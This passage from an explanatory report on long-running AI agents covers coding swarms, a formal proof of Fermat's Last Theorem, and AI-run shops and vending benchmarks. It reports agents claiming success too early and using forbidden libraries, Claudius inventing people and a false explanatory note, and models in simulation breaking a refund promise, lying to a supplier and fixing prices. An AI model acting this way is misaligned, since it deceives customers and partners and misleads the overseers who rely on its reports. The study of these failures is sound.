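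No agent was in charge. Each one worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a small text file, named after the task, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the later claim, and that agent had to pick another task. When an agent finished, it merged its changes into the shared version and removed its task file, and a new session began. The prompt included an instruction to keep progress files and long project descriptions up to date. An agent stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches and remaining tasks.

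Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. They printed only a few lines, to avoid filling the context window, and saved the details to a file. Claude can't tell how much time has passed and could spend hours running tests, so a fast option ran a random 1 or 10 percent of them. Each agent's sample stayed fixed, so the agent could notice when a test in it began to fail. Sixteen independent 10 percent samples cover about 81 percent of the tests.

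The agents could easily divide the work while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. Progress stalled when they began compiling the Linux kernel. Because this was effectively one giant test, all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Their progress files recorded what had failed but gave them no way to divide the task.

Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, to help the agents make progress again. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with Claude's compiler. If the kernel ran, the bug wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it didn't, the test switched some of those files back to GCC to narrow the search. This let the agents investigate different files and fix different bugs at the same time.

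The finished compiler could build Linux for three types of processor, passed 99 percent of most test suites and compiled the game *Doom*. It still needed GCC for one early stage of booting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own code for that stage was over 60 KB and the limit was 32 KB. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimizations off. Near the end of the project, new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini added automatic checks that blocked such changes, but further attempts to remove the compiler's limitations still often broke other features.

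Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Lattner argued that design and stewardship matter more when AI automates implementation. Carlini's run fits that argument, since the agents wrote all the code but a person noticed why they were stuck and built the test that let them make progress again.

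### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, set its agents to build a web browser from scratch. Lin, the engineer behind the project, recounts in *Towards self-driving codebases* that a first attempt with a single Opus 4.5 agent failed quickly. The agent lost track of its work and often stopped and claimed success when the browser was far from finished.

Lin then tried several equal agents that coordinated through one shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, but agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or edited the file without it. Twenty agents got only as much done as one to three would have. Carlini's 16 agents did much better with locks, probably because each lock covered a single task. A forgotten lock held up only that task, whereas in Lin's system it could hold up every agent.

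Removing the locks helped less than Lin had hoped. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents without a leader avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes, so the project could run for a long time without progress. Cursor therefore separated planning from coding. A later version made one agent responsible for planning, assigning tasks, reviewing code, merging changes and deciding when to stop. That agent began doing the work itself, paused at random and claimed completion too early.

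In the final design, a root planner was responsible for the whole project but wrote no code. It could hand part of the project to another planner, which could divide its part again. Each worker took one task, worked on its own copy of the code and returned a single handoff report covering what it had done, its concerns, its findings and any departures from the plan. A planner still received these reports after it had judged its part complete, and could issue new tasks in response.

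Agents had to rewrite their working notes frequently instead of adding to the end, one of several measures to keep them on task. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, reports a peak of about 2,000 agents running at once. The system made 10 million tool calls over the week and up to about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin says Cursor's experiments used trillions of tokens.

Anthropic's November harness requires each session to leave the code in good order, but Cursor had to relax that rule. When every commit had to be free of errors, one small mistake could stop the whole system, and many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin allowed a small, steady number of errors, since another agent would usually fix them soon, and suggested a final cleanup before release. An agent working alone has no other agent to fix its bugs, so any it leaves behind will still be there in the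 next session.

The browser only partly worked. Chief executive Michael Truell said it "kind of works" (Goldman, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, 2026). In a test reprinted in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), the Google homepage looked mostly correct, but the tab's name was garbled and a huge plus sign appeared near the search button.

Nobody had to intervene during the week-long run, according to Lin, but people had revised the instructions between runs. An early instruction to implement the web's technical specifications led agents to work at length on obscure features. The structure of the first simple browser couldn't support a full one. Agents also used outside libraries for parts they were supposed to write, until the instructions for a later run named the forbidden libraries. Progress notes wouldn't have fixed any of these problems, because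 the agents were following their instructions.

### A proof with 29,500 steps

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Formalizing a proof means writing every step in a language that a computer can check, in this case Lean. Anthropic's agents finished their formalization in 11 days. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had started such a project in 2024 and expected it to take ten years, according to 张 (2026), in *AI仅用11天完成费马大定理形式化证明，数学证明进入机器验证时代？*.

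In early attempts, agents forgot what others had already done, duplicated work and sometimes stopped cooperating. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) likewise attributes the failure of these attempts to lost dependencies and repeated work. The Prove2Me platform, from Columbia University, addressed these problems by storing the project as a graph of statements to prove, with links showing which statements rely on which others. Agents used the graph to choose their next task. They could also search plain-language descriptions of the theorems and reuse one that another agent had proved. Anthropic found the graph particularly helpful against "memory degradation" and for working in parallel.

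The graph serves the same purpose as a feature list, but with a much stricter test. In the chat clone, an agent decides whether a feature passes, while in the Fermat project Lean checks the proof, so an agent can't get a theorem counted as proved by judging it too leniently. A badly chosen intermediate statement could still waste days, so the agents checked one another's statements. But it couldn't lead to a false final result, because Lean checked the whole chain down to the goal.

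People wrote that one-line goal. Anthropic reports that they otherwise contributed no mathematics or Lean code, only encouragement and occasional comments on priorities. Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard's own account, identifies the agents' source as Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's 1995 exposition of the Wiles proof. Formalizing it was an enormous job, but human mathematicians had already worked out the proof.

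Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) recommends running agents for days or weeks on tasks that have a clear scope, have a clear measure of success and need human guidance only occasionally. The Fermat project meets all three conditions better than the browser project, where pages could look slightly wrong in many ways.

### When people have to read the result

Most commercial code has no checker like Lean, and people want to review it before using it. Cursor also used agents to move part of its own product to a different web framework. The work took more than three weeks, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. The result passed the company's automatic tests, but Lin said it still needed careful review. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 532 hours, or about 13 working weeks, to read just the added lines.

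People were more closely involved when OpenAI used coding agents to build a commercial product. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports on a talk by Brian Yang, whose team built the ChatGPT advertising product in six weeks without any human-written code. The team used several layers of tests, ran agents in isolated environments and reviewed the agents' proposed changes in batches. Yang listed sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents among the remaining problems, and he advised other companies to adopt the approach gradually.

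## Running a small business for months

A coding agent can run a test and find out within minutes whether its work is right. A shopkeeper who sets a price too low may not find out until the end of the month, when the bank balance also reflects many other decisions. Shopkeepers also have to deal with customers who argue with them. Since 2025, the AI safety company Andon Labs has been putting agents in charge of small businesses, some simulated and some real, to see how they manage over weeks and months.

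### A month in Anthropic's lunchroom

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop that an agent called Claudius ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. Claudius was built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the same model that filled its Pokémon folder with 413 files. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Under its instructions, the agent had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

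The agent could search the web, change prices, talk to customers on Slack and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. The same staff also posed as the wholesalers without telling the agent. The agent had tools for keeping notes, including on its balance and expected cash flow.

The agent did some of the work well. It quickly found two sellers of Dutch products when a customer wanted Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, and it started a pre-order service after another customer suggested one. It also refused orders for sensitive items.

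But the shop lost money. Its steepest loss came after an employee asked, not very seriously, for a tungsten cube and others decided they wanted metal cubes. The agent quoted prices without researching them, bought a lot of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind, though six cans cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that it had made up.

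The agent also gave a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99 percent of its customers. At that rate, an item bought for $2.00 and priced at $2.50 sells for $1.88, so nearly every sale loses money. When an employee pointed this out, the agent agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The discounts are the clearest case of a lesson that didn't last. The agent may never have written its decision down, and so lost it with the old context. Or it may have written a note but not read it, or read it and given the next customer a discount anyway. These failures need different fixes, and Anthropic does not say which occurred, only that learning and memory were "substantial challenges".

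On March 31, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional home of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

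The agent then worked out that the date was April 1. Its notes now described a meeting in which security staff told it that it had been modified to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place, but the agent repeated the story to employees and went back to running the shop. The false note gave it a way to end the episode, but also remained in its records. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, but points out that parts of the setup were deceptive, since the agent was using Slack when its instructions said email.

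### What one month can establish

A month is long enough to show that a failure is possible. The conversations also show how some errors happened, such as when the agent quoted a price for a metal cube before looking up its cost.

The final balance is weaker evidence because it depends partly on chance. Suppose a shop makes an average of $5 a day, with a standard deviation of $40 from day to day. Over 30 independent days, the expected profit is $150 and the standard deviation is 40 × √30, or about $219, so this profitable shop would lose money in roughly one month out of four. Over a year, the chance of a loss would drop below 1 percent. A single large order, such as a bulk order of tungsten, can make one month's result even less representative.

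A month without an error also doesn't show that the daily risk is low. An agent with a 9.5 percent chance of inventing a payment account on any given day would still have a 5 percent chance of going 30 days without doing so.

The customers were also unusual, since they were Anthropic employees who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. There was no comparison shop with another model, other tools or an empty notes folder, so the results can't show how much the model, tools or notes mattered, or whether the agent would have improved with more time.

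### New models, new tools and a chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on the second phase, describes a business that performed much better. The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had a customer database, an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser, reminders and a way to collect payment before ordering. A person still had to approve its purchases. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

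Anthropic also added two agents. Clothius designed and ordered merchandise such as T-shirts and stress balls. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. After Anthropic added Seymour Cash, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half.

However, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A refund gives up the whole price, as much revenue as four 25 percent discounts on the same item. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89 percent of the total. Its bookkeeping was also unreliable. One message put revenue at $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and the remaining gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too little. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence".

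Anthropic concludes that the business may have started making money in spite of its chief executive. Its assessments of the various changes are:

| Change | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|
| Newer models | A major change, with no separate estimate of its effect |
| A required check of prices and delivery times before answering a request | Among the most effective changes |
| Better research tools | Helped a lot |
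| Better prompts | Reduced unwise discounts and the all-night conversations |
| A separate agent for merchandise | Successful, partly because the roles were clearly divided |
| A chief executive | Not much help, and possibly a hindrance |

The required check made prices higher and promised waits longer, but also more realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory, because they help employees avoid mistakes that others have already made. Unlike the agent's own decision about discounts, a checklist in the prompt applies to every request, whether or not the agent remembers the reason for it. But people wrote the checklist after reading a month of the agent's errors, so they did much of the learning between the phases.

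The report doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the models, because Anthropic also kept changing the setup and customers grew tired of pressing for deals. To separate these effects, Anthropic would have had to run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools, with similar customers.

Several of the remaining failures had little to do with memory. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to set a price in advance for 400 pounds of onions to be bought in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. After a vote meant only to choose a name for the chief executive agent, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive. These situations had not come up in earlier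 sessions, so even perfect notes would not have contained the answers. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to treat customers as friends.

Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the setups in their newsroom. Futurism reports that the newsroom's agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, even though it also had a chief executive agent. The office shop's better financial results therefore depended partly on who its customers were.

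Andon Labs' statements suggest steady progress. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company wrote that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. One agent had offered customers credit at its happy-hour price, in effect lending them money on terrible terms. By June 2026, co-founder Lukas Petersson considered the machine in Anthropic's office about as well run as people could manage, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). That is the judgment of the company that built it, and it came after Anthropic's staff had spent a year finding the machine's weaknesses.

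### The simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), published a few months before Anthropic reported on its shop, simulates a vending machine business. Unlike a real shop, the simulation can start the same business over and over. The agent begins with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It finds products with a search engine, orders them by email, and instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human worker and stocks the machine, sets prices and collects cash. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies. A formula determines sales from the price, the weather, the season, the day of the week and the variety on offer.

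Each action moves the clock forward by five minutes to five hours. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save information in a free-text scratchpad, a store of labelled values, and a collection of texts that it can search by similarity. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, uses about 25 million tokens, and ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is the sum of its cash, the cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

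The standard design was five runs per model. One person also played for five hours, with no more preparation than the models had.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Days until sales stopped | Days until the window was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human, one run | $844 | $844 | Still selling at day 67 | – |
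| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Sonnet's average combines two very different kinds of run. Its net worth grew in only three of five runs, so those three must have averaged at least $3,360. In the best run, it tracked how fast each product sold and discovered that weekends were busier, which the human player never noticed. In the worst, it sold nothing. An agent that never trades loses only $2 a day, so the final net worth of $476 suggests that Sonnet gave up early rather than traded badly for months.

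Even in the best run, much of the score came from unsold stock. The agent kept ordering new products when the machine ran low, even though it had plenty in storage.

### A delivery that had not arrived

Many of the collapses began with the same small mistake. On the morning of the expected delivery date given in a supplier's email, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told its helper to stock the machine. The goods weren't due until later that day, so the helper reported an error. A person would probably have waited a few hours and tried again, but the agents tried to solve a problem that didn't exist.

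In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent also misread the bankruptcy rule, taking it to mean ten days without a sale. It wrote to executives who did not exist and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee continued, it reported a financial crime to the FBI, and it answered every further prompt to continue by insisting that the business was dead. Haiku checked its inventory only once, before the goods arrived, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. It sent the supplier daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent began writing the names of its tools as ordinary text instead of calling them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

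Recovery was rare but possible. One Gemini 2.0 Flash run stopped doing useful work and started writing a story about itself. Hundreds of messages later, it found that the delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It tried again and made some sales.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether such breakdowns came from the context window filling up. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was just 0.167. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled. They conclude that memory limits do not cause the breakdowns.

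The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation is 0.81, and that model's average and worst results are identical, as they would be if they came from a single run. Sales stopped after the window had filled for seven of the nine models, and within a week of that point for three of them. The test also doesn't separate two possible causes. A longer input might confuse a model, in which case failures should begin while the window is filling. Or the agent might lose facts it needs, which can only begin once the window is full and old text starts to drop out. Failures that begin after the window has filled are evidence against the first explanation but consistent with the second.

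Other evidence supports the paper's conclusion better. With GPT-4o mini, agents that could see 60,000 tokens did worse than those that could see 10,000, though they should have done better if lost text were the main problem. An agent can also make the delivery mistake without forgetting anything, by misunderstanding what an expected date means in an email it can still see.

Notes did little to help. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day, covering sales, stock and how the day had gone, but never reread any of them. Writing the summaries may have helped it reason at the time. The human player wrote down supplier addresses and account numbers.

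### A full year in Vending-Bench 2

The successor, which Andon Labs released in late 2025, runs for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers demanding refunds as new features. The score is now the money in the bank at the end, averaged over five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the harness trims the context at 69,000 tokens. The agent has tools for notes and reminders.

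Scores rose quickly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, which led in February 2026. In a later chart from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 finished with the most money, followed by GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The newer Claude Fable 5 finished behind all three.

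By August, Andon Labs was reporting results from Arena, a version in which several agents compete for the same customers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Competition changes the market, so that figure is not directly comparable with the others.

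All of these agents kept a business going for a simulated year, which most of the 2025 models could not do for three months. They could still have run it much better. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, nearly eight times Opus 4.6's score, though it calculated this figure rather than testing a human player.

A higher balance doesn't always mean better management. Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to pay it, reasoning that every dollar mattered. In Arena, it also fixed the price of bottled water with a competitor. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In the August contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

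The score rewards such conduct, and the instructions stress profit. The agent running the office shop was instead far too generous, so a model's success in the simulation is a poor guide to how it would treat real customers. That success is better evidence of the potential for harm, because an agent that can follow a plan for a year and deceive people when it is profitable could also make money for someone with harmful aims.

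Other researchers have built simulated shops. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several, including online stores and a supermarket, and observes that it is hard to tell from a final balance why an agent succeeded. Some of the newer tests therefore trace gains and losses to particular actions.

### A store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two businesses to the public. Both have human staff for the physical work and an agent as manager.

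| | Andon Market, San Francisco | Andon Café, Stockholm |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Luna, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mona, running on Google's Gemini |
| Starting money | $100,000 | $21,000 |
| First weeks | About $13,000 spent by late April | $5,700 in sales and under $5,000 left by mid-May |
| Autumn | $60,000 left in September | Fewer than 10 purchases on most days in November |

Luna chose the store's name, stock, prices and opening hours, and hired its staff. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes the result as a gift shop that stocked many candles and at first had no price tags. Luna forecast a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU that this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). The April spending figure comes from Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*.

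Five months after the store opened, an SFGate reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes the reporter's account, which says revenue was far below the cost of the model's tokens alone. The store had used up $40,000, or about $8,000 a month. At that rate the remaining money would last until the following spring, though part of the $40,000 probably went to one-off opening costs.

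Luna's attendance policy is the best example from these businesses of a note that existed but went unused. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna wrote the policy and then lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged training for months but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. If a program had shown Luna the policy whenever someone clocked in late, Luna would not have needed to remember it.

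Luna also kept asking a clerk to pick up a loose coaster that was really an electrical cover in the floor. Agents stuck in games repeat themselves in much the same way. The clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store while an AI had a checklist, though he also called Luna a decent manager. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna says it makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and asks its board about broken tools and uncertain strategy. Both accounts can be true, because ordering greeting cards is a different kind of work from keeping a shop open.

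The café started better. Mona arranged electricity and permits, hired two baristas and took in more than $4,000 in the first 14 days, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. That appears to include $1,269 from two one-off deals, in which a customer paid for 300 coffees to give away and a startup paid to have a pastry named after it. PBS's *The barista is human* shows that the money went quickly, although much of it paid for setting up the café.

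Mona was poor at ordering supplies. It sometimes bought too much bread, and at other times missed the deadline for ordering it, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that this happened because Mona completely forgets past orders once they drop out of its context window (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). If she is right, a running list of orders and stock, like the one Claudius received the year before, should prevent many of the duplicate orders.

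Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' report that its agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff expected them to explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. These were errors of judgment about what to order, which notes would not have prevented the first time. A note might stop Mona from repeating one, but somebody has to recognize the mistake first. In this case the baristas did, and they put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

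By November the café still wasn't profitable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that on many days the model's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. Many cafés and gift shops with human managers also fail in their first year, and neither business can be compared with a similar one run by a person on the same street. Their accounts show that these agents did not make a profit in these locations, but not how a person would have done with the same money.

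### Fifteen online businesses

In Andon Labs' later *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which has no shop or staff, agents think up their own online businesses and try to earn real money. In early December 2026, the 15 businesses on its page had made 12 sales in total, and all of them were losing money, with combined losses of $2,742. A same-day printing service for funeral programs had the largest loss, $503, after two sales, and a business with no sales had the smallest, $18.

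## Repeating mistakes that are already in the notes

As with Luna's attendance policy, a written lesson doesn't prevent mistakes by itself. The harness or the agent has to retrieve it, and the model has to recognize that it applies to the current situation and follow it.

Suppose each of these links holds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The lesson then works about 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so an agent that meets the same situation 20 times will repeat its mistake about ten times. Perfect retrieval would raise the success rate only to 64 percent. To reach 90 percent, each link would have to hold about 96.5 percent of the time.

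This calculation underestimates how often long loops occur, because whatever made the note ineffective the first time is usually still there the next time. If the lesson had an independent 51 percent chance of working at each encounter, ten failures in a row would happen less than once in a thousand tries, yet agents have repeated the same failure for thousands of steps.

### Walls, a tree and a key

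Claude's attempts at *Pokémon Red* include failures at every step of keeping and using notes. A viewer recalled that Opus 4.6, stuck in the boulder puzzles near the end of the game, once wrote down what a floor switch looked like. The note helped with later switches until the agent deleted it while tidying its memory.

Sonnet 3.7 had trouble following its notes. It wrote that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through an eastern barrier, but according to another viewer, it tried again every time the barrier came into view. It also favored places that its notes mentioned often. On one floor, it reached a ladder it had rarely found, then went back to a ladder it had seen hundreds of times to check where that one led.

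An agent that is searching should favor the places its notes cover least. If it instead chose between two ladders in proportion to how often its notes mentioned them, and the counts were 40 and 2, it would pick the familiar one 95 percent of the time, and each visit would add another mention.

Opus 4.5 had the right knowledge but didn't connect it with what was on the screen. To reach the fourth gym, the player has to remove a small tree with a move called Cut. The agent knew that Cut was involved, yet it spent about four days and 8,000 steps circling the top of the gym, trying to walk through walls and cut through the roof. The tree was in view at times, but the agent was looking for an open path and walked past it. It then left to do another part of the game, and when it returned more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost at once. Its failed attempts had long since dropped out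 of the context window, which may have helped.

The longest of these searches took place in Silph Co., an 11-floor office building where the player needs a Card Key that lies on the ground. Opus 4.5 treated items on the ground as worthless. It spent more than 50,000 steps rechecking the floors, compared with 29,000 for the whole game up to that point. It rarely noticed the key, and when it did, it often mistook the key for an unimportant character, even though the harness labeled such objects. It eventually picked up the key for no apparent reason. A list of searched floors doesn't help much when the agent can search the right floor and still pass over the key.

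### Repeats with the record in view

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses controlled tests to measure how much of this repetition comes from lost records. It counts a step as a loop only if the agent repeats a tool call with the same inputs and gets the same result. The tests mainly used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on CodeGym, a benchmark whose tasks take many tool calls. In one experiment with 300 histories, the model repeated its latest completed call 3.3 percent of the time when the record of that call was kept and 48.8 percent when it was removed.

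A visible record therefore helps a great deal, but even a small risk per action adds up over a run. At 3.3 percent per action, an agent would repeat itself at least once in about a third of 12-action runs. The observed rate was close to this, as 29.0 percent of runs contained a loop when the agent could see its full history.

When the harness compacted the history at about 4,000 tokens, the share of runs with loops rose to 57.3 percent. Forgetting explains part of the increase, but in a quarter of these runs the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context. Summaries that listed the actions already taken made little difference, and loops still occurred in 52.0 to 62.7 percent of runs.

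Agents may ignore general lessons even more readily than records of single actions. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents full records of past runs, short lessons drawn from such runs, or both. Performance usually fell when they removed the records or replaced them with irrelevant ones, but it hardly changed when they replaced the lessons with irrelevant advice or even strings of symbols. The pattern held in larger models too, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

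Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced a Qwen model's output. The record of the current attempt had the most influence in the later layers, while the lessons had little influence in any layer. This fits Sonnet 3.7's behavior at the barrier, where a wall on the screen affected it more than a sentence in its notes. Vague wording was part of the problem, so a specific note, like Opus 4.6's record of the exact squares it had checked, should work better than a general warning.

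Agents also overlook useful things they have just found, much as Opus 4.5 overlooked the key. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents were working. In more than 90 percent of attempts at AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, agents saw documentation for a command that would return the solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7 percent. In a set of command-line tasks, they found the solution in about 80 percent of attempts and used it in 37 to 50 percent. Some models may have avoided the solution because using it looked like cheating, which would make the test a less direct measure of what they failed to recognize. More reasoning helped on the command-line tasks, where one model's use of the solution rose from 11 to 37 percent, but barely changed the result in AppWorld.

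### Very long histories

Even if compaction causes loops, a larger context window may not prevent them. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a public stream on which Joel Zhang, an independent developer, had Gemini 2.5 Pro play *Pokémon Blue*. The model could read more than a million tokens, but once the context grew well beyond 100,000, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls the observation anecdotal.

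A simpler experiment found two tendencies that could keep an agent circling a gym for days. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) had Google's small Gemma 2 models choose repeatedly among ten options with unknown rewards. The smallest model was more likely to choose an option the more often it appeared in the context, even when its rewards were low. A larger version did not show this bias but was greedy, sticking to the best option it had tried and leaving others untested.

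The CodeGym results are consistent with Google's observation, because even the runs with the full history used only about 24,000 tokens per task, far below the length at which the Gemini agent began to repeat itself. An agent can lose the record of a failure if its context is too short, but it can also copy a failure that appears many times in a long context.

### Why loops last

A note that records a failure without its cause leaves the agent free to try something almost identical. "The door does not open" could mean that the door needs a key or that it is only a picture of a door. In one CodeGym run, an agent had to count clusters of servers. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same one each time, because it never marked that server as visited. The agent needed to know why the search kept returning the same answer, and a list of past searches doesn't explain that.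 Opus 4.5 spent 112,000 steps in a mansion in *Pokémon Red* partly because it couldn't work out which switches moved which barriers. (It also wrote down wrong answers.)

A strong expectation can survive many failures, especially if the agent loses count of them. Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure that an exit is in the east of a cave, and each search would find it half the time if it were there. After five failed searches, the probability should be

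0.95 × 0.5⁵ / (0.95 × 0.5⁵ + 0.05) = 37 percent,

so it is time to look elsewhere. If a summary keeps only "exit in the east, not found yet", the agent may start again at 95 percent after every compaction and never give up.

The Gemini agent had an expectation of this kind about a thirsty guard who blocks the way until the player brings a drink. In later remakes the drink has to be tea, which doesn't exist in *Pokémon Blue*, and the agent spent many hours looking for it. *Gemini 2.5* also reports that in mazes where the goal looks close but the only route is a long detour, the agent keeps heading straight for the goal.

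People also break out of loops because repetition becomes unpleasant. According to *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), people whose level of arousal is too low start exploring to raise it. The paper argues that to be curious in the computer-science sense, a machine would need to predict its surroundings, update those predictions as it acts, receive a reward for improving them, and choose actions based on that reward. An ordinary language-model agent has fixed weights and receives no such reward during a run. The developer pays for each step, but repetition does not become more tiresome for the model, even after hundreds of attempts.

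The agent may then choose an action simply because it is easy. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites research that traced some loops to models avoiding a correct action because it was harder. Some harnesses also set no limit on loops. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective bound, spread across 47 projects.

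### Critics and loop detectors

Developers have often responded by adding a second model to criticize the first. In early 2025, Sonnet 3.7 wandered the Mt. Moon cave for 69 hours, at times deliberately losing battles to return to the entrance and look for a route that didn't exist. It got through after a reviewing copy of the model in its harness flagged the loop. Zhang's harness had a similar critic, which read the player's context every 25 turns. However, Google found that the critic sometimes contributed to fixations. It received the same goals and summaries as the player, so an error in them could mislead both.

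Neither stream tested the same agent with and without its critic. The closest comparison involves the self-critical agent Reflexion. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, ran it on three benchmarks with three models, and it beat a plain ReAct agent in all nine combinations, by 0.3 to 25.3 percentage points. (The paper's main subject is wrong lessons that give rise to new ones.)

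Self-criticism helped much less when an agent was already stuck. Chen and colleagues compared it with several other measures on CodeGym, using Qwen3-8B with compaction.

| Measure | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
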